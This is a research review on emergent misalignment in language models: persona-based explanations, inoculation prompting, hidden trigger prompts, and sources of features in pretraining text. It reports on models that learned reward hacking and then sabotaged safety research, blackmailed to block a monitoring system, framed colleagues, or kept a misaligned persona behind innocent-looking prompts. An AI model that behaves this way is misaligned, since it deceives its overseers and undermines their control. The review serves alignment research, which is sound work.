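| 0 | 99.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 90.2% | 8.2% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 56.9% | 36.9% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 32.3% | 67.7% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 2.5% | 97.5% |

After three insecure answers, incompetence is the best explanation because it started out nine times as likely as malice. But each insecure answer multiplies the odds of malice over incompetence by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, so after ten answers malice is about 40 times as likely. The model would then predict that the Assistant will behave like a malicious person on every subject, including those absent from training.

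Now suppose the user asked for insecure code. All three characters would supply it with the same probability, say 0.95. The common factor cancels, so the probabilities stay at 99%, 0.9% and 0.1% however many examples the model sees. This is how the persona selection model explains why Betley and colleagues' class dataset did not make GPT-4o broadly misaligned.

The conclusion depends heavily on the invented numbers. If the incompetent programmer also wrote insecure code 90% of the time, malice would never rise above 10%. A sceptic could add that most insecure code comes from careless people, so the persona selection model could also have explained the fine-tuned models staying benign. But the training answers were insecure every time, which is a worse record than ordinary carelessness would produce, and even a rise to 10% would make malice a hundred times as likely as before. Still, nobody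 has measured these probabilities in a real model, and the persona selection model is better at explaining results than at predicting their size.

Predictions about new cases would be more persuasive. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes the reverse experiment, which trained a helpful-only model to behave safely in two categories, harassment and illegal acts. The resulting models were safer across a broad benchmark, including in categories the researchers had filtered out of the training data. A general habit of refusing would explain this without any appeal to character. The training also gave models particular ethical outlooks. Those trained on consequentialist answers, which judge acts by their results, agreed more with consequentialist beliefs than with beliefs about duty. This fits the persona account better, though a model could also learn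 such beliefs directly from the arguments in its training examples.

### Where fine-tuning departs from Bayes

Taken literally, the calculation predicts far more misalignment than was observed. Six thousand insecure answers should leave no doubt that the character is malicious, but the GPT-4o model in the original experiment gave misaligned answers in only a minority of cases. The gap is smaller than it looks, because a malicious character need not sound malicious in every answer. Fine-tuning also changes weights in small steps, and each step may not shift the model as much as one more example would shift an ideal reasoner's beliefs. Marks and colleagues themselves think the strict version of the idea, that fine-tuning simply conditions a predictive model on new evidence, is somewhat too strong.

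Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code in two ways, with the same data, starting weights and prompt template. Low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, shifted the model's activations towards the misaligned persona. Full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, did not. Both runs contained the same evidence about who wrote the code, so the difference must come from how each training procedure fits that evidence.

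The word "selection" also suggests that the model can still play its other personas as well as before, which may not be true. Costa and Vicente had models fill in questionnaires in various roles. Models fine-tuned on harmful data chose extreme ratings more often and gave less consistent answers when they answered the same question again in the same role. In Qwen3-235B, the activations for different personas also varied along fewer dimensions than in the original model or a harmless control. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) also points out that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the new persona will be, or whether it will account for all of the model's behaviour.

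### Archaic bird names

Marks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a stranger result. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also began to give the number of US states as 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889. In the persona account, a speaker who uses such names probably lives in the nineteenth century, so the training makes it more likely that the Assistant does too, and its other answers change to fit that period.

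Old bird names are harmless, so an account based only on a variable for harm could not explain this result. An account based on inferring who is speaking explains both this result and emergent misalignment, but the inference doesn't need to involve a person. A field guide and a government almanac from 1880 share a date but no character, and a model that had learned to estimate when a text was written could generalize in the same way. The result supports the broader idea that models infer the source of a text, which may be a character, from small cues.

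### Inoculation prompting

If bad examples cause broad misalignment because of what they imply about the Assistant, changing what they imply should prevent it. Inoculation prompting does this by rewording the training prompts to ask for the bad behaviour, then testing the model without the added words. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added the system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that each caused emergent misalignment without it. One contained insecure code, another answers that exploited flaws in how a task was graded, and the third unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Each time, the prompt greatly reduced broad misalignment, but the model still learned the narrow behaviour in the data.

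The benefit depended on the prompt's content. For insecure code, a prompt stating that the model's code often has a subtle error also worked, but a similarly worded placebo that didn't mention errors did not. The benefit therefore cannot come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

The recorder solos are hard to explain if emergent misalignment depends on harmful training examples, since bad taste in music is harmless. Tan and colleagues propose that the model still infers malign intent from the answers, and that the prompt provides another explanation for them. This is plausible, because someone who keeps professing such tastes may well be trying to provoke people.

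Yet their explanation of how inoculation works does not depend on the idea of a character. A prompt that asks for the trait makes the training answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere. They showed the same effect by training a model on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt told the model to speak Spanish, the model later answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. Speaking Spanish is not evidence of a bad character, so the prompt could not have worked here by removing such evidence.

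Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, studied a behaviour even less like a character trait. They trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews on data in which every review that mentioned ambience was positive. Instructing the model during training to rate such reviews more highly largely kept it from relying on this false pattern later. In four of five tests, prompts that brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training also tended to inoculate against it better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90, the highest being for the restaurant reviews.

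The success of inoculation is therefore weaker evidence for the persona selection model than it first appears. It shows that a model generalizes from whatever in its training data the prompt doesn't explain. In emergent misalignment, that may be the writer's malice, but inoculation would work just as well if it were something else.

Small changes in wording also have effects that are hard to explain by an inference about character. Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected a model against excessive agreement with users much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". A human reader would draw the same conclusion about the speaker from either instruction.

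### Rewarding a model for cheating

The most practical application of the persona selection model comes from Anthropic's work. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that allowed reward hacking, or earning the reward through a trick without doing the task. System prompts hinted at the available tricks. The models learned to cheat and also began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious actors and reason about harmful goals. When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but did not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns the part of a bully in a school play.

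Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect independently with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that a correct program would fail. A model could pass by making the program exit before any test ran or by hard-coding the expected outputs, and the system prompt hinted at both. They averaged ten measures of misalignment into one score. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being introduced. In another, a trading assistant could frame a human colleague, which would lead the firm to expand the assistant's role.

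Misalignment rose as the models began to cheat. The five runs without inoculation ended with misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Models trained with an inoculation prompt also cheated, but their scores were close to those of models that never learned to cheat. This agrees with Anthropic's result, though in a replication, Golechha and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested.

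Jose and Stastny then tried to change what cheating implied before the reinforcement learning began. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. Afterwards the model spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended that view when challenged and judged its own cheating more leniently. By the logic of the Pangolin experiment, cheating should no longer have counted as evidence of bad character. But when these models learned to cheat, they scored between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than every run without the documents. The documents alone had raised the score on the monitoring test before reinforcement learning, which accounts for part of the difference, but the gap remained when the researchers left that test out.

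A model's stated opinion of an act can thus differ from how training on that act changes the model. The likeliest reason is that the documents amounted to only some 200 million tokens, a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus in which cheating presumably goes with other kinds of bad conduct. Other attempts to inoculate in advance have done better. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the version with the best reported result reduced the rate of misalignment outside the training domain from 0.41 to 0.17. The persona selection model can accommodate both results, but it did not predict which documents would change the inference and which would backfire.

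### Misalignment behind a trigger

Inoculation may also leave the misaligned persona in place but only restrict when it appears. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt. The models behaved well without a system prompt, but misalignment returned under several innocent ones, such as an instruction to be "maximally truth-seeking". Neither the original model nor a model trained on secure code showed this misalignment under those prompts.

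Their most vivid experiment used 3,000 harmless examples and 90 questions in a distinctive format, with answers that match Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. After ordinary training on this data, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format. The team then tried inoculation, repeating the training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This failed in one of ten runs, which they set aside. In seven of the other nine, the model gave the name at most 1% of the time without a system prompt. With the training prompt restored, the rate was close to 100%. It was also substantial with the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters", although when the team trained with another inoculation prompt, a much narrower range of prompts triggered the behaviour.

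The persona selection model can explain a character that appears only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues call these "conditional personas", and people also behave differently at work and at home. The result for the prompt with the opposite meaning is harder to explain, because nobody would infer that a speaker is Hitler from an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters. The language model seems to have tied the persona to the prompt's wording as well as its meaning, which looks more like learned association than reasoning about a speaker.

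These experiments trained models on fixed answers, often written by another model, whereas Anthropic's reinforcement learning trained models on their own answers, with written reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested how much the source of the answers matters by training GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions falsely. When another model had written the answers, restoring the inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers to the standard open questions 21.6% of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was 11.6%, and prompts with similar or opposite meanings no longer triggered any misalignment. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped in a related experiment. Realistic training may therefore leave narrower triggers, which could remain even if a model shows no misalignment on standard questions.

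### Agency outside the persona

Even if training shapes the Assistant's character, that character may not explain everything an AI assistant does. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is and describe a range of possibilities.

In one extreme view, the underlying network is like a shoggoth, a tentacled alien that wears the Assistant as a mask. It has goals of its own, plays the Assistant only to serve them, and could stop in unfamiliar circumstances. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system or a simulation engine. It runs the Assistant but has no goals, so any goal-directed behaviour belongs to the character.

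The router view falls between them. On this view, later training adds a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to run. Suppose that developers train a model to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a well-informed character who lies. Or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the switch misleads the user even though no character lies, so a search for dishonest personas would find nothing.

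Given text outside the chat format, assistant models mostly continue it as a pretrained model would, with no sign of a hidden agent pursuing a plan. But they are not pure simulators either. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a dice problem and a plan to poison a city's water. The model wrote the result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the pretrained model usually gave both results about equal probability, so assistant training had affected what the model wrote in the user's voice. This could mean that the network has preferences of its own, or that the Assistant's traits have spread to other characters.

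If all goal-directed behaviour comes from personas, then broad misalignment must too, and it is reasonable to ask which texts the model learned that persona from. But if a network can also have goals outside any persona, it could become broadly misaligned without drawing on a character.

Two arguments favour a large role for personas today. First, later training mostly brings out abilities that the pretrained model already has. Second, reusing a character is an easy way to fit the training data, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. Characters fit assistant training well because a helpful person could plausibly have written the replies in almost all of its conversations.

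Heavier reinforcement learning could weaken both arguments. More training gives a network more chance to learn new behaviour from scratch, as game-playing networks do. Marks and colleagues cite Donoway and colleagues (2025), who found that small pretrained models seemed to acquire new abilities when fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles. Training on tasks unlike anything people do in text, such as running hundreds of factories or interpreting sensor readings, would also make human-like characters a poorer fit. Marks and colleagues noticed no decline in the usefulness of their account during 2025, when this kind of training grew substantially, though this is only an impression. Tools for reading activations may also understate any change, because features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones.

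### Stories or correlated behaviour

The Bayesian calculation does not require stories. "Malicious" is a label for a hidden cause that makes some acts more likely, and the calculation would be the same if the label were "faulty machine" or "printed in 1880". The model needs data in which the same source produces several kinds of behaviour, so that seeing one kind gives evidence about the others.

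Two experiments show that researchers can create such links without telling a story. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in Spanish when the system prompt was "You are Bob" and in capitals when it was "You are Alice". The training gave Bob no history or motives, only an association with Spanish. "You are Bob" then inoculated against Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak it, although "You are Alice" worked less well for capitals. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 19,000 synthetic documents that described reward hackers as favouring consequentialist ethics. When that model later learned to cheat, it gave consequentialist reasons much more often. Learning to cheat had no such effect on the original model, which had no strong link between the two traits.

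Both experiments used models already trained on a great deal of text about people, and both stated the link in terms of a named or described agent. They show that a model can learn a new link from little text, but not that it could learn to make such inferences without any narrative data.

They also taught each link directly, and emergent misalignment probably depends on a less direct one. Few documents are likely to contain both a careless database query and a wish to enslave humanity. To connect them, a model needs an intermediate concept that many documents link to each one. The concept of a malicious person fits, and human writing is full of malicious people. This is the best argument that characters affect how broad the misalignment is, as well as its style.

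A model might also learn a similarly broad hidden cause from data other than stories. For example, a model could be trained to predict the inspection records of thousands of suppliers, where those who cut corners on wiring also deliver short weight, falsify dates and skip safety checks. A single variable for a supplier's reliability would improve all of these predictions, and fine-tuning on bad wiring might then lead the model to expect false dates. To test whether the correlation between faults is responsible, one could train a second model on the same records after shuffling each kind of fault separately between suppliers. Each fault would be as common as before, but the faults would no longer occur together in the same suppliers. If fine-tuning on bad wiring spread to other faults only in the first model, correlated behaviour would be enough for that kind of generalisation. The suppliers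 would still be run by people, but the model would have read nothing about their motives.

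## Villain, moral category or tone of voice: what the features may represent

The features inside misaligned language models may not necessarily represent a character. Wang and colleagues interpret latent #10 as "a simulated character with consistent traits", but they also note that many of their ten strongest latents look like context features, which stay active over long stretches of a document and have no obvious link to the words that activate them. Such a feature could track who is speaking, how wicked the content is, or how the passage sounds. These coincide in most human text, because villains tend to say wicked things in a sneering voice. Finding out which one a feature tracks therefore requires examples in which they don't occur together.

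### Five candidates

| Candidate | What the representation stands for | What it predicts about a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Particular figure | One named individual, real or invented, such as Sauron | Answers that match that individual's life, opinions and manner |
| Villain archetype | The stock bad character, who enjoys harm and wants power | Theatrical malice on most subjects and a self-description to match |
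| Trait cluster | Dispositions that tend to go together in real people, such as callousness and manipulation | Several such traits rising together, roughly as they do in people, with or without theatrical language |
| General wrongness | Failure to meet whatever standard applies, whether moral, technical or aesthetic | Bad answers of every kind, including wrong facts and bad taste |
| Tone | A manner of speaking, such as sarcasm | The same manner everywhere, with harmful content only where the manner brings it along |

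Only the first three are character concepts, since they tie behaviours to a person or a kind of person. If the representation is of general wrongness or a tone of voice, the second premise of the dependence claim is false.

The candidates also differ in where a model could learn them. A particular figure comes from texts about that figure, and storytellers largely invented the villain archetype, so both need narrative data. A trait cluster is a fact about people, so if callous people also tend to lie, the pattern should appear in personnel files and psychological surveys as well as in novels. Statutes, recall notices and bug reports could teach general wrongness. Learning a sarcastic tone doesn't require a plot, but sarcasm exists only where a speaker means something other than what they say, and such speech counts as narrative data in the broad sense.

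The idea that the features represent one particular figure is the easiest to set aside. A model can learn to play such a figure, as the Hitler experiment showed, but OpenAI's reasoning models referred to several bad characters after training on bad advice or code. The villain archetype is meant to capture how these characters resemble one another.

The archetype does explain the style of many answers. Soon after the original experiment, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *On Emergent Misalignment* that the models were not strategically evil but seemed to choose "what would sound the most evil right now". Announcing a wish to enslave humanity, for example, fits a pantomime villain better than a capable schemer. Mowshowitz also called the models "antinormative", meaning they do whatever seems superficially worst, and this description fits general wrongness at least as well as it fits the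 villain archetype.

### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

If fine-tuning brings out a villain, the model should identify itself as one. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct separately on six datasets: insecure code and bad advice on finance, medicine, extreme sports, law and security. They asked each resulting model 350 questions about subjects such as stereotypes and dangerous activities, repeating each question ten times. Another language model rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severely harmful). The researchers kept the worst answer to each question and counted it as harmful if its rating was above 3.

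They also showed each model two descriptions of AI systems, one clearly aligned and one clearly misaligned, and asked which it resembled more. They later repeated this test with Llama-3.1-70B.

| Training data | Qwen: harmful answers, worst of ten | Qwen: chose the misaligned description | Llama: chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 95% |
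| Extreme sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 76% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% | 1% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% | 10% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% | 14% |

The Qwen models trained on security and legal advice were about as harmful as those trained on finance, yet they chose the aligned description every time. A further test split the models the same way. The researchers showed each model one of its own answers beside a substitute of opposite harmfulness and asked which it would be more likely to write. The finance model chose its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was harmful. The insecure-code model chose its own answer 97% of the time when it was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was harmful. Weckauff and her colleagues call models like the finance one "coherent-persona" and models like the insecure-code one "inverted-persona".

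Deceitfulness alone doesn't predict which datasets produce which type, and the researchers don't know what does. A defender of the villain archetype can point out that con artists also claim to be honest, but bad medical advice is presented as sound too, and the medical model nearly always identified with the misaligned system. In the researchers' preliminary analysis of activations, the direction that tracks harmful behaviour was almost at right angles to the one that tracks self-assessment in every model, which suggests that training could move one and leave the other nearly unchanged. A villain concept that combined conduct and self-image would not produce this pattern.

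The split is probably less sharp than the zeros in the table suggest. Some of the misaligned descriptions featured discriminatory opinions, such as the view that gender equality is unnecessary, and these may not fit a model that gives reckless legal advice. When the researchers asked the Qwen models to rate themselves from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the inverted-persona models scored between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had shifted their self-ratings, but not far enough to change a forced choice. Each dataset also had just one training run, although the replication on Llama makes a fluke unlikely.

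### Bad taste as a cause of misalignment

*Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (Anders Woodruff, 2025) tested the effect of harmless training data. Woodruff fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on open questions about music, architecture and similar subjects, each with a reply that expressed an unpopular taste. The later inoculation experiments took their out-of-tune recorder solos from this work. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to the original team's questions 15.9% of the time on average. A control dataset that expressed popular tastes in the same contexts and with the same force caused notably less misalignment. Unpopular tastes still caused misalignment when the replies stated them mildly and explained them at length, and the results also held in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

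Woodruff had noticed that models misaligned by training on medical disinformation, lies or reward hacking tended to prefer unpopular art and music. He selected some of those preferences, asked Claude to generate more, and tested whether training on them would cause misalignment. The result is good evidence that taste and misconduct share some internal variable. It is weaker evidence that any eccentric preference would cause misalignment, because he started from tastes already associated with it.

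General wrongness predicts this result most directly, since bad taste fails a standard without hurting anyone. A trait cluster can also explain it if the model infers a person who enjoys provoking others. Readers of Woodruff's post suggested ways to distinguish these explanations. One proposed having the model admit its tastes sheepishly, because someone embarrassed about liking a derided band isn't trying to shock. Another asked whether the fine-tuned model was evil or merely unpopular, and proposed testing it on sound but unpopular advice, such as not following your passion when choosing a career. Woodruff's mildly worded version is some evidence against provocation as the whole explanation, but mild wording doesn't necessarily convey embarrassment.

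Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared the misalignment directions that different datasets produce in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They computed each direction by subtracting aligned activity from misaligned activity, which does not assume that the direction represents a character. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The directions from the bad medical advice and bad taste datasets had a cosine of 0.80, averaged over layers. A variable for physical harm alone would not easily explain this similarity.

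The researchers then rewrote the taste dataset as code, with a function called `preferred_music_style()` returning the same preference for recorder solos. The cosine similarity with medical advice fell to −0.12. Rewriting the medical advice as code lowered its similarity to the original version to 0.46. The new format did not improve the tastes or make the speaker more virtuous, so any representation of general wrongness or a villain should have remained in the direction. These directions must therefore partly represent the format of a conversation. Li and colleagues add that prompting a model to be evil affects it differently from fine-tuning, which also counts against the villain archetype as an explanation.

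*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) provides independent evidence that some models mix up different kinds of good and bad. The study used 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral, each in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but the correlation was 0.46 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.40 in Gemma-3-27B. On a scale from −10 to 10, the Qwen model rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77, although the sentence is perfectly grammatical. Intervening on the direction for morality corrected the confusion.

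This supports the idea of a general wrongness feature less than it first seems to. Morality affected the grammar ratings, but grammar hardly affected the morality ratings. To explain emergent misalignment, the effect would have to run the other way, from faulty code or odd taste to moral conduct. Cho and colleagues also found the confusion with grammar mainly in open models and not in the closed ones they tested, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are closed, show some of the clearest emergent misalignment. They tested neither of those two models, though they did test the smaller GPT-4o mini.

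### Errors without sarcasm

In experiments by Wang and colleagues, training on subtly wrong answers, which are inconspicuous and full of technical detail, caused slightly more misalignment than training on cartoonish ones. If the features mainly represented a sarcastic tone, such sober data should have caused little misalignment. Some of the difference between the two datasets may come from scoring, since the grader treated satirical or absurd answers as incoherent rather than misaligned, and models trained on obvious errors produced more of them. Even so, a dataset with little sarcasm was enough to cause the full effect.

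The content of the misbehaviour also changed with the data. Models trained on subtle errors were less likely to recommend illegal acts than those trained on obvious ones. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violations of privacy, and were notably less likely to give incorrect answers. One could describe these as different tones, and the latent that became more active after training on subtle errors represents understatement. But a tone account would then need a separate tone for each dataset, and its main attraction is that a single tone could explain misbehaviour on every subject.

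The same results also count against the idea that the features represent general wrongness, as does the finding that steering with latent #10 left GPT-4o's accuracy intact. Costa and Vicente tested four models on a sample from MMLU, a multiple-choice examination in 57 subjects, and found no statistically detectable loss of accuracy after training on insecure code. A variable for failure of every kind should have lowered those scores. A defender could narrow the variable to harm, but then recorder solos should not cause misalignment. Or the defender could say that a multiple-choice examination looks too little like the training data to activate the variable. This is plausible because format matters so much elsewhere, but it makes the account harder to refute.

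The remaining candidate is a category narrower than error and broader than harm, perhaps what people disapprove of when somebody freely chooses it. This might include a professed love of ugly music, but not usually a wrong answer about a solvent's boiling point. The category is close to Mowshowitz's "antinormative". Without text about people, it is harder to learn than the distinction between working and faulty code, because disapproval requires somebody who disapproves.

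### Traits that go together in people

Psychologists use the term Dark Triad for three traits that tend to occur together: narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) first gave questionnaires and behavioural tasks to 318 people. They then fine-tuned seven language models to answer standard personality questionnaires with the highest or lowest possible score on one trait or all three, which produced 56 models. The Machiavellian dataset had only 36 items, each a statement followed by strong agreement or disagreement.

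Training on those 36 items also raised the other two traits. On a different questionnaire with a five-point scale, average Machiavellianism rose from 2.73 to 4.22, psychopathy from 2.16 to 3.86 and narcissism from 2.65 to 3.60. Psychopathy rose more than narcissism, and it was also more closely related to Machiavellianism in the human sample. In dilemmas where both duty and consequences counted against a harmful act, these models endorsed it in 54.0% of cases, up from 22.3%. Models trained to be narcissistic scored higher on self-reported understanding of other people's feelings, as narcissistic people did in the survey.

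The agreement with human psychology is impressive for such small datasets, but it has gaps. Every type of dark model scored highest on Machiavellianism, including those trained to be narcissistic or psychopathic, so the traits are less distinct in the models than their names suggest. Narcissistic models told the most lies, which matches a correlation in the human data, but the statistical analysis behind that correlation predicted new participants' narcissism no better than guessing the average. The tests used ratings and yes-or-no choices, whereas emergent misalignment usually appears in open answers. The models' training data also presumably included a good deal of psychology, so they may have learned from it how the traits are supposed to go together.

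A model may represent a cluster of traits as several variables rather than one. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) reports that amplifying autoencoder features associated with the Dark Triad in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct increased exploitation but not deception, and that the model's antisocial circuits are separable. These traits can also occur separately in people, since many callous people are blunt. But the more separable the traits are, the less a concept of one kind of person explains the result.

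In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explicitly trained models to show particular traits. They had GPT-5 answer user questions about health, careers and car maintenance as an assistant that was evil, sycophantic or "hallucinating" (confidently making up facts), with 6,000 answers per trait in each subject. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on these answers and compared the evil versions with models trained on OpenAI's incorrect advice. The evil data caused strong misalignment, while the incorrect advice caused almost none. The incorrect advice also lowered MMLU scores, which the evil data barely changed. Su and colleagues conclude that misalignment comes from a shift in disposition rather than from corrupted knowledge.

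Two things weaken this comparison. First, GPT-5 was told to make the evil answers overtly malicious and focused on causing suffering, so a model that goes from malicious health advice to malicious career advice has generalised much less than one that goes from insecure Python code to saying humanity should be enslaved. Second, the near-zero result for incorrect advice is much lower than the rates Vetter and colleagues found in open models of similar size. Differences in the data, training or grading could explain this gap.

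The most useful result may be that the other two traits, flattery and confident fabrication, also spread across subjects, and the models expressed them more strongly than evil. This kind of spread therefore doesn't seem specific to villains. Su and colleagues define character as any stable behavioural tendency that persists across contexts. That definition doesn't require a person, so a general habit of giving bad answers would count. Their work is therefore evidence for a hidden variable that controls many behaviours, but not specifically for a character concept. They also describe their evidence from persona vectors as correlational and do not claim that character is the only such variable.

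### When characters blur together

If any of the five candidates is right, training strengthens a specific representation. Costa and Vicente suggest that training may also damage the mechanism a model uses to tell characters apart, an effect they call "persona-model collapse". To test this, they had GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B answer 30 questions about moral values while playing each of 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora. They repeated every question ten times per character and compared the original models with versions trained on either secure or insecure code.

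GPT-4o chose the top or bottom of the six-point scale 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after secure code and 73% after insecure code. The measure of consistency within a character fell by an average of 75% after insecure code, but it also fell by 60% after secure code, so most of this instability comes from fine-tuning in general. The two kinds of fine-tuning differed more clearly in how far answers moved when they varied, which was usually one point after secure code but often two or more after insecure code. GPT-4o's answers moved by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 combinations of character and question after insecure code, compared with 2 after secure code and none before fine-tuning.

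GPT-4o showed the same pattern on a general personality questionnaire. It made no mistakes on a simple lookup task that required the same kind of numerical reply, so it had not merely lost the ability to follow instructions.

"Collapse" is an awkward name for some of these findings. Different characters' average answers moved 70% further apart on the researchers' measure, presumably because the answers had moved to the ends of the scale. The evidence from activations fits the name better but is modest. In the final layer of Qwen3-235B, the effective number of dimensions along which 1,000 characters varied fell by 10.5% after training on insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only half a point. Each condition had one training run.

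When Costa and Vicente asked the original models to play a toxic character, the models rated care and fairness low. Most models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, rated nearly every moral value highly, including those two. The simpler reading is that these models no longer distinguished much between values, although a villain might also lie on a moral questionnaire. If so, latent #10 could be active because the boundary between the Assistant and other characters has weakened, rather than because the model has settled on a villain.

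### What each candidate would mean for the dependence claim

The evidence suggests that the features represent several loosely linked dispositions rather than a single character. Some resemble traits that tend to occur together in people, while others look like a general representation of what people disapprove of. The training data affect which dispositions grow stronger. The villain archetype explains the theatrical answers, but not the models that disown their harmful output or rate care and fairness highly. Tone affects the style of the misbehaviour and probably some of its content.

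If the features represent a villain archetype, they would give the most support to the claim that emergent misalignment depends on character concepts learned from stories, because a model has few other places to learn that archetype. A trait cluster would preserve the second premise, that the representation is a character concept, but weaken the third, that the model learned it from narrative data, because records of what people did could show which traits go together without describing motives. A tone of voice would weaken the second premise but preserve the third, because it is not a character concept but does come from human speech.

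The case that emergent misalignment depends on character concepts would be weakest if the features represented general wrongness. A model might learn even a narrower version, based on disapproval, from complaints, penalties and rejected work, without any concept of the sort of person responsible. A version based on failure alone would need only a standard and examples that fall short of it, which a system could find in test results or game scores. The results for factual accuracy count against the failure version in language models, whose training text is full of people's judgements, but they don't show what a system would learn if its data distinguished only success from failure.

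## Tracing the features to the text they came from

The third premise of the dependence claim is that models learned their bad characters from narrative data. Researchers can test this by searching for the text that most activates a feature, or by pretraining new models on different text and comparing the results. Searching takes far less compute, but it shows only that a feature and a text match. Finding out what the text caused requires pretraining new models.

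### Four models and a million web pages

Vetter and colleagues worked backwards from features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned copies of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and other copies on good advice in the same fields. They then looked for autoencoder features that were more active after fine-tuning on the harmful advice than on the good advice.

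Most of the features that rose most had no obvious connection with misconduct and responded to things like the structure of a prompt. The team chose 126 candidates, mainly by reading their labels, and steered the well-behaved copies with each one. Twenty-five caused coherent misalignment. The strongest, in Gemma 3, responds to attempts to jailbreak an assistant into an "evil" or uncensored mode. Steering with it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% after the most effective fine-tuning. Features picked at random from those that rose most almost never caused coherent misalignment in the three models for which the team reports this check, so the labels help to identify causes.

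The strongest features in the other models respond to different kinds of text. One of Gemma 2's top two responds to megalomaniac declarations and the other to moralising about gender roles. Llama's top feature responds to propagandistic praise, and Qwen's to the view that the end justifies the means.

To find matching text, Vetter and colleagues took a million pages from Common Crawl, an open archive of the web, with equal numbers from each of 24 topics. For each of 23 features, they ranked the pages by the feature's average activity over the whole page. Gemma 3's jailbreak feature was most active on pages about fictional villains. Other features matched pages about coercive control, including first-person accounts of abuse and reports of vigilantes that present harm as self-defence. The sarcasm features matched pages with a mocking tone on almost any subject. Overall, the top pages were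 mostly blogs and opinion posts on political or moral subjects, and descriptions of characters from fan sites.

Nearly all of this text is narrative in the broad sense, but much of it isn't a story in the everyday sense. The search results are therefore stronger evidence that models learned these features from people writing about wrongdoing and about each other than that they learned them from fiction.

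The million pages stand in for the models' undisclosed pretraining data. This is probably a minor weakness, because web pages make up much of any such corpus. A more serious weakness is that ranking pages by activation shows where a concept applies, which may not be where the model learned it. For example, some adult advertising also ranks high, apparently because of its urgent calls to action, but models probably did not learn about villainy from advertisements. Vetter and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and say that adding or removing high-ranking pages during pretraining was beyond their budget.

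### What teaches a concept and what triggers it

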